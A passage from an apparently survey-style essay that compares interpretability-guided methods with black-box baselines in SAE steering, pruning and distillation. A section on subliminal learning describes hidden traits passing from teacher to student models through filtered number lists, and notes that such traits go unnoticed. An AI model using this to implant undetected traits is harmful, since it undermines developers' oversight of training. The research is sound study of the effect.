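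The single success shows that the test can be passed. None of 20 other directions from the same SAE had a comparable effect, and suppressing the feature changed accuracy on medical and general questions by at most one point. In two of the failed cases, accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points. A feature that is specific to the target can therefore make suppression much less damaging, but the usual selection method rarely finds one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found a similar weakness in steering, where replacing half of the top-ranked features with random ones from slightly lower ranks sometimes improved results.

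### Discovery and control

SAEs may still be useful for discovery, as Nanda suggested. While preparing their experiment on harmful requests, the DeepMind researchers noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They fixed the dataset, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAE. Researchers can sometimes find such flaws with simpler methods too, as Kantamneni and colleagues did by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

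Some evidence suggests that SAEs are better than random selection at finding meaningful directions. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) used an SAE to look for such directions in a collection of steering vectors, and compared the results with vectors picked from the collection at random. After the same filtering, 36 of the SAE's directions remained, compared with 13 of the randomly picked vectors. The SAE also scored higher at extracting concepts in six of seven comparisons, though the filtering accounted for part of its success.

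Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable where no data isolates what someone wants to change. For example, a classifier might guess people's professions partly from their gender, in a dataset where profession and gender always go together. No labelled examples can separate the two, but a person could read the descriptions of the SAE features and switch off those about gender. Even here, a simple baseline that deletes gendered words from the text worked well. Marks accepts that this made the task easier than expected, but maintains that few other methods could handle harder cases of this kind.

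In unlearning, the forget and retain sets usually already specify what to remove and what to keep, so RMU and fine-tuning can learn the difference directly from examples. Interpretable features would have a clearer advantage if there were no good forget set for the knowledge being removed. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* offers some support for this. It reports that its method needs less data than gradient-based ones and can work zero-shot, without examples of what to forget.

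## Whether informed pruning beats random pruning

Researchers who prune a model for one task try to remove only the parts that the task does not need. Immediately after pruning, this usually reduces performance less than removing the same number of parts at random. The difference can shrink or disappear after recovery training, which is standard when researchers remove whole heads or neurons.

### How pruning methods choose what to remove

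Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its size, $|W_{ij}|$, and ignores the input that the weight multiplies. A small weight on a very active input can matter more than a large weight on an input that is nearly always zero. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore introduced Wanda, which scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ by

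$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2.$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ for every token in a sample of text, and $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Removing the weight changes the output at token $t$ by $W_{ij}X_{tj}$. Squaring these changes, adding them up and taking the square root gives $S_{ij}$, so the score is the total error from removing this one weight.

Suppose an output has four inputs, and a method has to remove two of the four weights:

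| Weight | Input norm | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Magnitude pruning removes the last two weights, and Wanda removes the first two. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared error is $1.5^2 + 2.0^2 = 6.25$ for magnitude pruning and $0.8^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.89$ for Wanda. Large language models have very uneven inputs. Sun and colleagues cite a finding that, in models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few activations are around 100 times larger than typical ones. When inputs are correlated, the errors from two removed weights can cancel or add up, which SparseGPT accounts for and Wanda does not.

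These methods try to preserve a layer's output, whatever the model uses it for. An ablation score measures how much a chosen task depends on a component. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, define it for a group of weights $g$, such as all the weights into and out of one neuron:

$$s_g = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta) - L(\theta_g^*)\big]\Big|$$

The average is over the task's data, $L$ is the loss, and $\theta_g^*$ is the network with the weights in $g$ set to zero. This requires a separate test for every neuron, and even a small language model has over 100,000 of them. The attribution score estimates the same quantity from a gradient:

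$$\hat{s}_g = \Big|\sum_{i \in g} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,(-\theta_i)\Big|$$

One gradient calculation scores every group. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weights go to zero, which can be badly wrong. If the loss is $(w-1)^2$ and training has reached $w = 1$, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution score, but removing the weight raises the loss by 1. Michaud and colleagues compared attribution scores with the actual changes in loss from removal in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The logarithms of the two had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream.

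None of these methods requires knowing what a component does, so Wanda and SparseGPT are black-box baselines, like magnitude pruning. Ablation and attribution scores do localize the computation, because they identify the components that affect a particular task. But someone can use attribution to prune a model for Python code without knowing whether a neuron tracks brackets or recognises comments. Beating random pruning with these scores is therefore evidence of where a computation happens, not how it works.

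### Early experiments with attention heads

Two studies from 2019 used pruning to learn what attention heads do. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig removed heads from a trained translation model and from BERT, without retraining them. The translation model's encoder had 96 heads, and removing one at a time made a statistically significant difference for only eight, four of which improved the translations when removed. When they removed many heads at once, in order of a gradient-based score, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance noticeably fell.

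They inferred that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model. This condition matters because two heads may each compensate for the other's removal, as some pairs of knowledge neurons do.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues interpreted a model's attention heads before pruning them. In a model that translated English into Russian, they found heads that attended to a neighbouring word, heads that followed grammatical relations such as the one between a verb and its subject, and a head that attended to the rarest words in a sentence. They then gave each head a gate and continued training with a penalty for open gates, so that the model learned to use as few heads as possible. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality from 0 to 100, by only 0.15 points. The heads with recognisable functions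 tended to be pruned last, so the researchers inferred that these heads account for most of what the heads contribute to translation.

This result is better evidence for an account of the mechanism than a count of removable heads is. The pruning procedure did not use the interpretations, so it could have removed the specialised heads first. But the model kept training during pruning, and the remaining heads could have taken over functions from the removed ones. The model's ability to translate with ten heads therefore does not show that it relied on those ten before pruning.

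### Entangled skills in small networks

If each skill had its own neurons, an engineer could keep one skill and delete another by pruning. Michaud and colleagues tested this in small networks with two hidden layers. Each input had 18 task bits and six control bits, and each control bit referred to its own three task bits. When only the first control bit was on, the network had to output whether that bit's three task bits contained an odd number of ones. When the first three control bits were on, it had to do the same for all nine of their task bits together. The networks learned this nine-bit skill and a second one that used the other three control bits and the other nine task bits, so a network could have used entirely separate neurons for the two skills.

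The researchers ranked the neurons by their ablation scores on the first skill, pruned those with the lowest scores, and then gave the network 1,000 steps of recovery training on that skill alone. This is a better test than most because 1,000 steps are too few to learn the nine-bit skill from scratch, so if performance came back, part of the original mechanism must have survived.

They pruned each network as far as they could while recovering 98% accuracy on the first skill. In many networks they could also recover some of the second skill, so the two were entangled. Some neurons had high ablation scores for both skills. But entanglement varied a lot with the random seed, and in some networks the same procedure removed the second skill completely.

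Further training could separate the skills. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained a network for 10,000 more steps on the first skill, with an added penalty proportional to

$$R(\theta) = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}.$$

This penalty pushes all the weights of an unneeded neuron to zero together. Afterwards the network could be pruned more heavily, and the second skill did not come back at any sparsity. Like training with masked gradients, this shows that developers can localise a skill, but not that the skill was localised before, since the extra training reorganised the network and gave it no practice at the second skill.

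### Python code in a language model

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B for a practical task, predicting Python code. They computed attribution scores on 1,024 documents and removed the neurons and residual-stream dimensions with the lowest scores. For comparison, they removed equal numbers at random. They then trained both kinds of pruned model on Python documents to recover lost performance.

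The models pruned by attribution started out better, but those pruned at random caught up. In one comparison, the researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream dimensions. After 5,365 training steps, the model pruned by attribution matched the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the model pruned at random had a loss of 1.301.

Michaud and colleagues concluded that the network does not seem to be divided into Python and non-Python neurons, or at least not in a way that attribution can detect. That qualification matters because the attribution scores for residual-stream dimensions were almost unrelated to the true effects of ablation, so half of the informed choice was close to random. The scores predicted the effects of ablating neurons much better, so a comparison that pruned only neurons would be a fairer test.

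During recovery training, the pruned models may also have learned things about Python that the original had not. The original had no extra Python training, so a pruned model could match its loss without recovering everything that pruning removed. Still, the pruned models needed much less data to reach a given loss than networks trained from scratch, so even random pruning must have left a lot of useful structure in place.

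Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the two kinds of pruned model only on Python. One kind might have kept much more knowledge of history or French than the other, which would matter to a developer who wanted a model that could only write code.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning*, found that random pruning was also a strong baseline for removing whole units from language models, particularly when they removed only a small share. They then combined random and informed pruning by grouping neurons at random and pruning by the size of their activations. This performed about as well as gradient-based methods and was up to 50 times faster. If random groups are good enough, analysing which neurons belong together may add little.

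### When the choice matters

The choice of weights matters a great deal when a model gets no recovery training. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from the original LLaMA models and tested them immediately. These are average accuracies on seven tasks:

| Method | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Magnitude pruning | 46.9 | 62.7 |
| SparseGPT | 54.9 | 66.3 |
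| Wanda | 54.2 | 66.7 |

Pruning with Wanda reduced accuracy less than half as much as magnitude pruning did in the smaller model, and almost not at all in the larger one. But Wanda's advantage came from measuring the inputs without interpreting them.

An average score can also hide large losses on particular tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Training-Free Structured Pruning of LLMs* found that pruning without retraining barely affected performance on some tasks but seriously harmed it on others, even when it removed little of the model. Removing whole layers usually did less harm than removing smaller units within layers, though removing smaller units allows a more precise choice of what to remove.

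Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, compared an informed choice of neurons directly with a random one. They used Qwen models specialised in mathematics or programming, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights. For each neuron they calculated

$$S_n = \frac{\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma_n},$$

where the numerator is the neuron's average activation on the model's speciality minus its average on general questions and dialogue, and $\sigma_n$ is its standard deviation. They removed between 5% and 35% of the neurons, starting with the lowest scores. At every level and in all four models, this did less harm than either of two random selections.

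They also removed the neurons with the highest scores. The models came close to failing after losing about 5% of their neurons, and at about 10% they could no longer do their speciality at all. Their answers to general questions and dialogue changed relatively little, which is fairly good evidence that the high-scoring neurons matter particularly for mathematics or programming. The general test was lenient, though, because it measured how similar the pruned model's answers were to the original's, not whether they were right.

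The low-scoring neurons were also of some use. Removing 35% of the neurons from the 7-billion-weight mathematics model cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 94.5% to 57.9%, and recovery training raised it only to 73.8%. Siam and colleagues point out that their score measures only the difference between a neuron's activations on two kinds of text, so their method can remove a neuron that is quite active on both. They compared it with random pruning only before recovery training, so their finding doesn't conflict with the Llama result, where attribution also had an advantage at first.

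The choice between informed and random pruning probably matters more when researchers remove more of the model. Xu and colleagues found random pruning most competitive at low pruning ratios, as we would expect if networks have some spare capacity. Removing 5% of the neurons at random might take out few that are essential and have no backup, but removing half will take out many. It is less clear how much of this disadvantage remains after long recovery training, since the models that Michaud and colleagues pruned at random caught up after losing half their neurons.

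### Choosing which heads to repair

Researchers face a similar choice after pruning, when they decide which components to repair. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this, RestoreLCC, in *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*. It subtracts each attention head's activations in the pruned model from those in the original, and finds the main directions in which they differ. A probe then tests whether adding back the main lost direction makes the head's response to a question easier to match with the right answer than with a similar wrong one. RestoreLCC selects the 10% to 25% of heads with the best probes and trains a vector to add to each head's output.

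The researchers tested it on LLaMA-7B after Wanda had removed half the weights. These are average accuracies on seven tasks:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unpruned | 59.99 |
| Pruned, without repair | 54.09 |
| Repaired at random heads | 57.57 |
| Repaired at heads that changed least | 58.14 |
| Repaired at heads chosen by probes | 58.83 |

Choosing heads by probes improved the score by 1.26 points over choosing them at random. Repairing random heads had itself improved the score by 3.48 points, so nearly three quarters of the benefit did not depend on the selection. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights, reached 56.27, which was lower than the score from repairing random heads. Wang and Veitch found a similar result for truthfulness once they optimised their edits.

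The vectors also suggest that some of the damage was easy to undo. RestoreLCC adds the same vector to a head's output for every input, so it cannot restore different facts for different questions. When the researchers trained it on yes-or-no questions, several of the vectors pointed towards words such as "yes" and "no". Much of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from a general shift in the model's activations, or from difficulty answering in the right form, while the knowledge was still in the remaining weights.

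### Why recovery training weakens the inference

Many pruning criteria are designed to find the parts of a network whose removal raises the loss least. Removing exactly those parts is called oracle pruning. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested whether choosing parts this way leads to better models after retraining. They trained about 37,000 models, mostly image classifiers. For each way of pruning a network, they recorded the training loss right after pruning and the accuracy after retraining.

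They measured the relationship with Kendall's coefficient,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of pruned models, $C$ is the number of pairs in which the model with the higher loss also has the higher accuracy, and $D$ is the number in which it has the lower accuracy. If the loss after pruning perfectly predicted the result of retraining, $\tau$ would be −1.

In a tiny network for recognising digits, each layer had only ten units, so the researchers could try every possible choice. When they removed two units from one layer, $\tau$ was between −0.60 and −0.76, depending on the layer. When they removed eight, it was −0.44, −0.09 and +0.24. For larger networks they sampled random ways of removing half the filters (the units of an image network) in each layer. The last column gives the share of choices that did better after retraining than the one with the lowest loss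 after pruning:

| Network | Choices sampled | $\tau$ | Did better than the lowest-loss choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 25.3% |
| VGG19 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 71.2% |
| ResNet18 | 160 | 0.19 | 36.9% |

In these networks, the damage immediately after pruning barely predicts how well the model performs after retraining, but a tenth of the full retraining was enough to predict the final ranking well. However, a sample of random choices probably contains none as good as a careful criterion would find, and the relationship between initial damage and final performance might be stronger over a wider range of choices. The researchers also accept that choosing weights by their effect on the loss still works for methods without retraining, such as SparseGPT.

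A simple example shows how retraining can hide a difference between two choices. Suppose that two neurons both respond to the same feature, and the model's answer depends on

$$3a + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are their activations. On the task, both are equal to 1, so the total is 4. Removing the first neuron lowers the total to 1, and removing the second lowers it only to 3. An ablation score correctly ranks the first neuron as more important. But recovery training can raise the weight on whichever neuron remains to 4, and the two pruned models then give exactly the same answer.

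Recovery training therefore makes success likely even when the researchers chose the wrong parts. By the earlier likelihood-ratio argument, the retrained model's success is then only weak evidence that they chose correctly. The success of the *P² Law* formula, which ignores what heads and neurons do, also supports this conclusion.

Training can also change what the remaining parts do. In the example, the second neuron had a small role in the original model, but the pruned model's answer depends entirely on it. A researcher who fully understood the pruned model would be wrong to conclude that the original model worked the same way.

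A component's importance depends partly on which other components are present, so pruning some components changes how much the others matter. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama models by a gradient-based score similar to attribution, then scored the surviving components again before any retraining. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 after they removed 10% of the components, and 0.69 to 0.77 after they removed 50%. Components near the top and bottom of the ranking mostly stayed there, while those in the middle moved most.

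Salim and colleagues also found that models lose the ability to follow instructions before they lose much knowledge. When they removed 30% of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while its scores for knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually. A pruned model may therefore fail a mathematics test because it no longer answers in the expected form, so the failure doesn't show that the removed parts stored mathematics. Recovery training on general instructions also tended to help more than training on mathematics problems, even on the mathematics test.

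With enough training, it may hardly matter which parts of a network are pruned. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, found that a network pruned at random before any training can learn to match an unpruned one. Such a network has no learned mechanism to preserve when it is pruned, so its success cannot depend on identifying the important parts.

A comparison is more informative if the random control gets the same recovery training and researchers report results before, during and after it. If informed pruning reached the same loss as random pruning in a tenth of the steps, it would still be useful and some evidence for the localization. It also helps if the recovery training could not teach the skill by itself, as in the parity experiment.

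### Compression guided by interpretability

The criteria above ignore what components do, and some researchers think that this makes compression worse than it needs to be. Gupta (2026), in *Capability-Guided Compression*, proposes using sparse autoencoders to decide how much to prune from each part of a model. The proposal gives each attention head a "capability density", the geometric mean of three quantities:

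$$\delta = \left(\tilde\beta\,\tilde H\,\Psi\right)^{1/3}$$

Here $\tilde\beta$ is the share of the SAE's features that the head uses, $\tilde H$ measures how evenly it uses them, and $\Psi$ measures how much the active features overlap between different kinds of text. Gupta's theory predicts that heads with high density are less redundant, so pruning should keep them.

The only test so far used GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 384 attention heads. Gupta trained an SAE for each head and kept half of the weights that carry the heads' outputs into the residual stream. The original model had a perplexity of 26.68. Pruning every head equally raised it to 27.57, and sparing the high-density heads raised it to 27.87. As a check, Gupta spared the low-density heads instead, which gave 27.86. The density scores made no useful difference in this test. They also did not predict how much damage removing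 a single head would do (correlation −0.077, not statistically significant).

Gupta also emphasises that density had almost no correlation with Wanda's scores (−0.054), and concludes that it captures new information, but the same would be true of random numbers' correlation with those scores. Gupta attributes the poor compression results to the small, uniform model, to training the SAEs on only about 65,000 tokens, and to perplexity being a poor measure of reasoning. These explanations are plausible, but the predicted benefits for larger models remain untested.

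Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, had more success with a simpler idea. They found that pruning did the most damage to SAEs in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, and suspected that errors from earlier layers were accumulating there. So they removed only 20% of the weights at the start of the model, increased the share to 60% by the middle layers, and kept it there until the end. Compared with removing 50% from every layer, this lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT.

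The interpretability measurement did improve pruning, though all four pruned models still predicted text poorly. Gupte and colleagues call the result preliminary. They tested the schedule in one model and compared it only with uniform pruning, not with OWL, an existing method that chooses how much to prune from each layer by counting unusually large activations. An engineer could also have found the rule "prune early layers less" without an SAE, by trying a few schedules.

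### Pruning can make interpretability tools less reliable

A smaller model is not automatically easier to interpret. Gupte and colleagues took SAEs that other researchers had trained on unpruned models and applied them to pruned versions, without retraining either. If pruning changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, it changes the activations that the SAE receives. For inputs $x$, the average squared size of this change at a single layer is

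$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W\,x\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top\big), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top].$$

The larger $\varepsilon^2$ is, the worse the SAE's reconstruction can become. Magnitude pruning ignores $\Sigma$ and keeps only $\|\Delta W\|^2$ small. Wanda uses the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which contains each input's average squared size, and SparseGPT uses the whole matrix. Gupte and colleagues therefore expected magnitude pruning to harm SAEs the most and SparseGPT to harm them the least.

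They removed half the weights from Gemma-2-2B and averaged the results over its 26 layers. The first measure in the table is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE can reconstruct. The second tests whether switching off selected features still removes an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. The third tests whether switching off the features for one concept affects that concept and leaves others alone. Higher is better in each case:

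| Model | Variation reconstructed | Removing an association | Affecting one concept only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.045 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.793 | 0.182 | 0.013 |
| Wanda | 0.863 | 0.250 | 0.033 |
| SparseGPT | 0.847 | 0.230 | 0.033 |

Magnitude pruning was clearly the worst, as the theory predicted, but the theory did not predict that Wanda would do as well as SparseGPT or slightly better. Pruning also damaged interventions more than reconstruction. After magnitude pruning, the SAE could still reconstruct most of the activations, but its features had lost more than two thirds of their score for changing one concept without affecting others. A researcher who checked only reconstruction could easily miss this and trust feature-based edits that no longer worked as intended.

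The size of the effect varies between models. In Mistral-7B, magnitude pruning did not change the score for removing an association, but it more than halved the score for affecting only one concept. These figures are less certain because they cover only three layers.

These results show that an interpretation made before pruning may not apply afterwards. A pruned model may still be as easy to understand as the original, because a new SAE trained on its activations might work as well as the old one did before pruning. Gupte and colleagues leave it to future work to test this and to check whether the new SAE would find the same features.

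## What distillation shows, and what replacing a network with a readable program shows

A pruned model keeps some of the original network's weights, so it may keep part of the original mechanism. A distilled student usually starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's answers, so its success reveals even less about how the teacher works. Researchers have also tried compressing networks into things people can read or check, such as short programs and proofs. These are much harder to produce without knowing how the network works.

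### What the student learns from

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its usual form. Their version divides a classifier's score $z_i$ for each possible answer by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher sees a photograph of a BMW and has three possible answers:

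| Answer | Score | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8 | 98.17% | 66.5% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 1.80% | 24.5% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% |

Mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck is unlikely, but mistaking it for a carrot is much less likely still, and that difference is useful information about how the teacher generalises. Now take a student with scores of 8 for the car, 0 for the garbage truck and 4 for the carrot. It gives "car" the same probability as the teacher, so training on the correct label alone would treat the two as equally good. The distillation loss compares all three probabilities:

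$$T^2 \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ are the teacher's probabilities and $q_i$ the student's, both at temperature $T$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the factor $T^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. The student's mistake about trucks and carrots gives a loss of 0.07 at $T=1$ and 2.5 at $T=4$. The gradient with respect to the student's score $z_i$ is $T(q_i - p_i)$, which for the truck at $T=4$ is $4 \times (0.090 - 0.245) = -0.62$, so a training step raises the truck's score.

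Only $p_i$ comes from the teacher. Hinton and colleagues chose this deliberately because they thought people too readily identify a network's knowledge with its weights. They proposed treating that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs.

A large network's outputs carry a lot of information that a smaller network, the student, can learn from. On a test of handwritten digits, a student made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also learned from a larger network, which itself made 67. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test after they adjusted a single number that set its general tendency to answer "3".

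They also distilled the average predictions of ten speech-recognition networks into one network the same size as each of them. The distilled network classified 60.8% of short stretches of sound correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten together and 58.9% for a single network trained without distillation. The ten had started from different random weights, so the distilled network probably had no single mechanism to copy.

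A student network that performs well shows that a network of its size can do the task, but one can train it without knowing how either network does the task. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) compared the internals of teachers and students and found that distillation can produce students that differ significantly from their teachers and are less robust to the removal of components.

### Pruning a general model against distilling a student

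Michaud and colleagues also compared pruning with distillation. They began with a network that recognised all ten digits and wanted small networks that recognised only the even ones. They trained some from scratch, distilled others at $T=20$, and made the rest by pruning the general network in two ways. They recorded how many neurons each small network had and how many training examples it needed to reach 97% accuracy.

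For a given size, both kinds of pruning needed fewer examples than distillation did. Aggressively pruned networks could also consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which students and networks trained from scratch could not. So networks that small can do the task, and the students failed because training did not find a solution. A student's failure therefore doesn't show that its size is too small, although a student's success does show that its size is enough.

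For Python, Michaud and colleagues compared their pruned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, after recovery training, with students of various sizes distilled from random weights using an 8-billion-weight Llama model as the teacher at $T=2$. The pruned models needed much less Python text than students of the same size to reach a given loss. The researchers call this finding tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

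The comparison counts only the data used after pruning begins. The pruned models started with weights from Llama's long general training, while the students started with random weights, so the results reflect the starting weights as much as the choice between pruning and distillation. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which students did substantially better if they had general training before distillation. Distilling into a student with general training, or using the teacher's probabilities during recovery training, would separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the method.

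The result suggests that trained weights contain structure useful for Python, which a new network learns only slowly from outputs. But the researchers did not have to find that structure, since models pruned at random recovered as well as those pruned by attribution.

Another of their experiments suggests why general training might help. Networks had to learn to tell whether 16 chosen bits contained an odd number of ones. When they trained only on this task, none of 40 networks learned it within two billion examples. When they also trained on four simpler tasks, each using four of the 16 bits, 27 of 40 learned it. A student that sees only Python may lack simpler skills that a general model already has, though nobody has tested this explanation for Python.

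### Traits that pass unnoticed

A student can also pick up something that nobody meant to teach it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, summarise the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking three-digit numbers.
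3. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The student trains on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat". Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in an open Qwen model, and reported that teacher and student had to share a base model. Later studies found weak transfer between different base models.

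A rough calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same weights and that the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\Delta$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs on some prompt change by about $J\Delta$. One step of training the student to match them changes its weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and

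$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

So whatever the prompt is about, the step never moves the student's weights against the teacher's change, and usually moves them partly in the same direction. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so this guarantee no longer holds. The calculation applies to the cat experiment only if the system prompt acts like a small change in weights. Even then, moving partly towards the teacher's weights does not necessarily produce a preference for cats.

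How often subliminal learning occurs depends heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on context. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the same prompt, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA.

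In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, tuning the learning rate separately for each kind of training. Students limited to rank-one weight changes named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for students whose weights could all change. Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the effect, and full training could produce it with far more data. Feng and colleagues therefore think the cause is anything that favours simple solutions, including LoRA.

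They also review several rival explanations of subliminal learning. One is that making "owl" more likely also makes certain number tokens more likely. Another is that the trait passes through the few places where teachers with different traits would have continued a list differently. A third is that the student learns a direction in activation space that has roughly the same effect as the teacher's system prompt. Researchers can therefore produce subliminal learning reliably while still disagreeing about how it works. A developer who checked only how well the student continued number lists would think the distillation had succeeded and miss the new trait.

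### Distilling a model after unlearning

A student can also fail to learn some of its teacher's knowledge, which can be useful. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* began with a language model with 100 million weights, trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The aim was to remove its knowledge of Korean. A second model, called the oracle, had trained only on the English text.

The researchers trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. They trained a randomly initialized network in the same way. Then they trained all three models further on Korean. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the other two, which learned it at about the same rate. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication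 and division.

This is unusually direct evidence that matching outputs is not enough. The two students behaved almost identically, even on Korean text, but one still had knowledge of Korean in its weights.

In practice nobody has an oracle, so the researchers used the bilingual model as the teacher after unlearning Korean with one of three ordinary methods: gradient difference, RMU, or a method that makes the model's predictions on Korean as uninformative as possible. With each method, distilling the teacher into a new network made the removal last longer, and sometimes it held up nearly as well as if the network had never been trained on Korean. Distillation worked less well when the teacher had unlearned badly. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher got only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems right, compared with 80% for the best teacher.

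Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one before distillation:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$ are the weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. With $\alpha = 0$ the weights stay the same, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the network starts again from random weights. More damage made the removal last longer but required more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant as one that had never trained on the unwanted data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much computation.

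The method worked less well on hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B. It made relearning slower, but scores on general academic questions fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had similar trade-offs. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training.

Distillation can remove knowledge permanently without locating any of it, by discarding or damaging all the old weights and teaching the network only the behaviour that someone wants to keep. Lasting removal was supposed to be an advantage of understanding, so an informed method that achieves it should be compared with distillation as one of its black-box baselines, and the comparison should include the resources each method uses.

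### Training a student to copy a circuit

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (*Circuit Distillation*, 2025) tried to transfer the mechanism itself from teacher to student. They used two tasks for which earlier research had studied the attention heads responsible. In entity tracking, the model reads that the keys are in Box C and the phone is in Box A, and must say what Box C contains. In the other task, the model reads that Sarah puts a book in a drawer and leaves, and that Tom then moves it to a shelf. It must say where Sarah believes the book is.

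The teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and the students had 1 or 3 billion. Wadhwa and colleagues switched off heads one at a time in each model and paired each student head with the teacher head whose removal had the most similar effect. They then trained the student to give the teacher's answers and to make the paired heads respond alike, by minimising

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs}} (1 - \mathrm{CKA}).$$

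CKA, or centered kernel alignment, measures whether two heads treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two heads' outputs on a set of inputs, with each column's average subtracted, and $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(LL)}}.$$

It is 1 when the two patterns of similarity are the same up to scale, even if the heads have different sizes. These are the accuracies of the larger student:

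| Training | Entity tracking | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 58% |
| Match the teacher's probabilities, all weights | 78% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers only, circuit heads | 77% | 62% |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 63% | 49% |
| Answers and whole layers | 79% | 63% |
| Answers and matched heads | 82% | 65% |
| Teacher | 85% | 76% |

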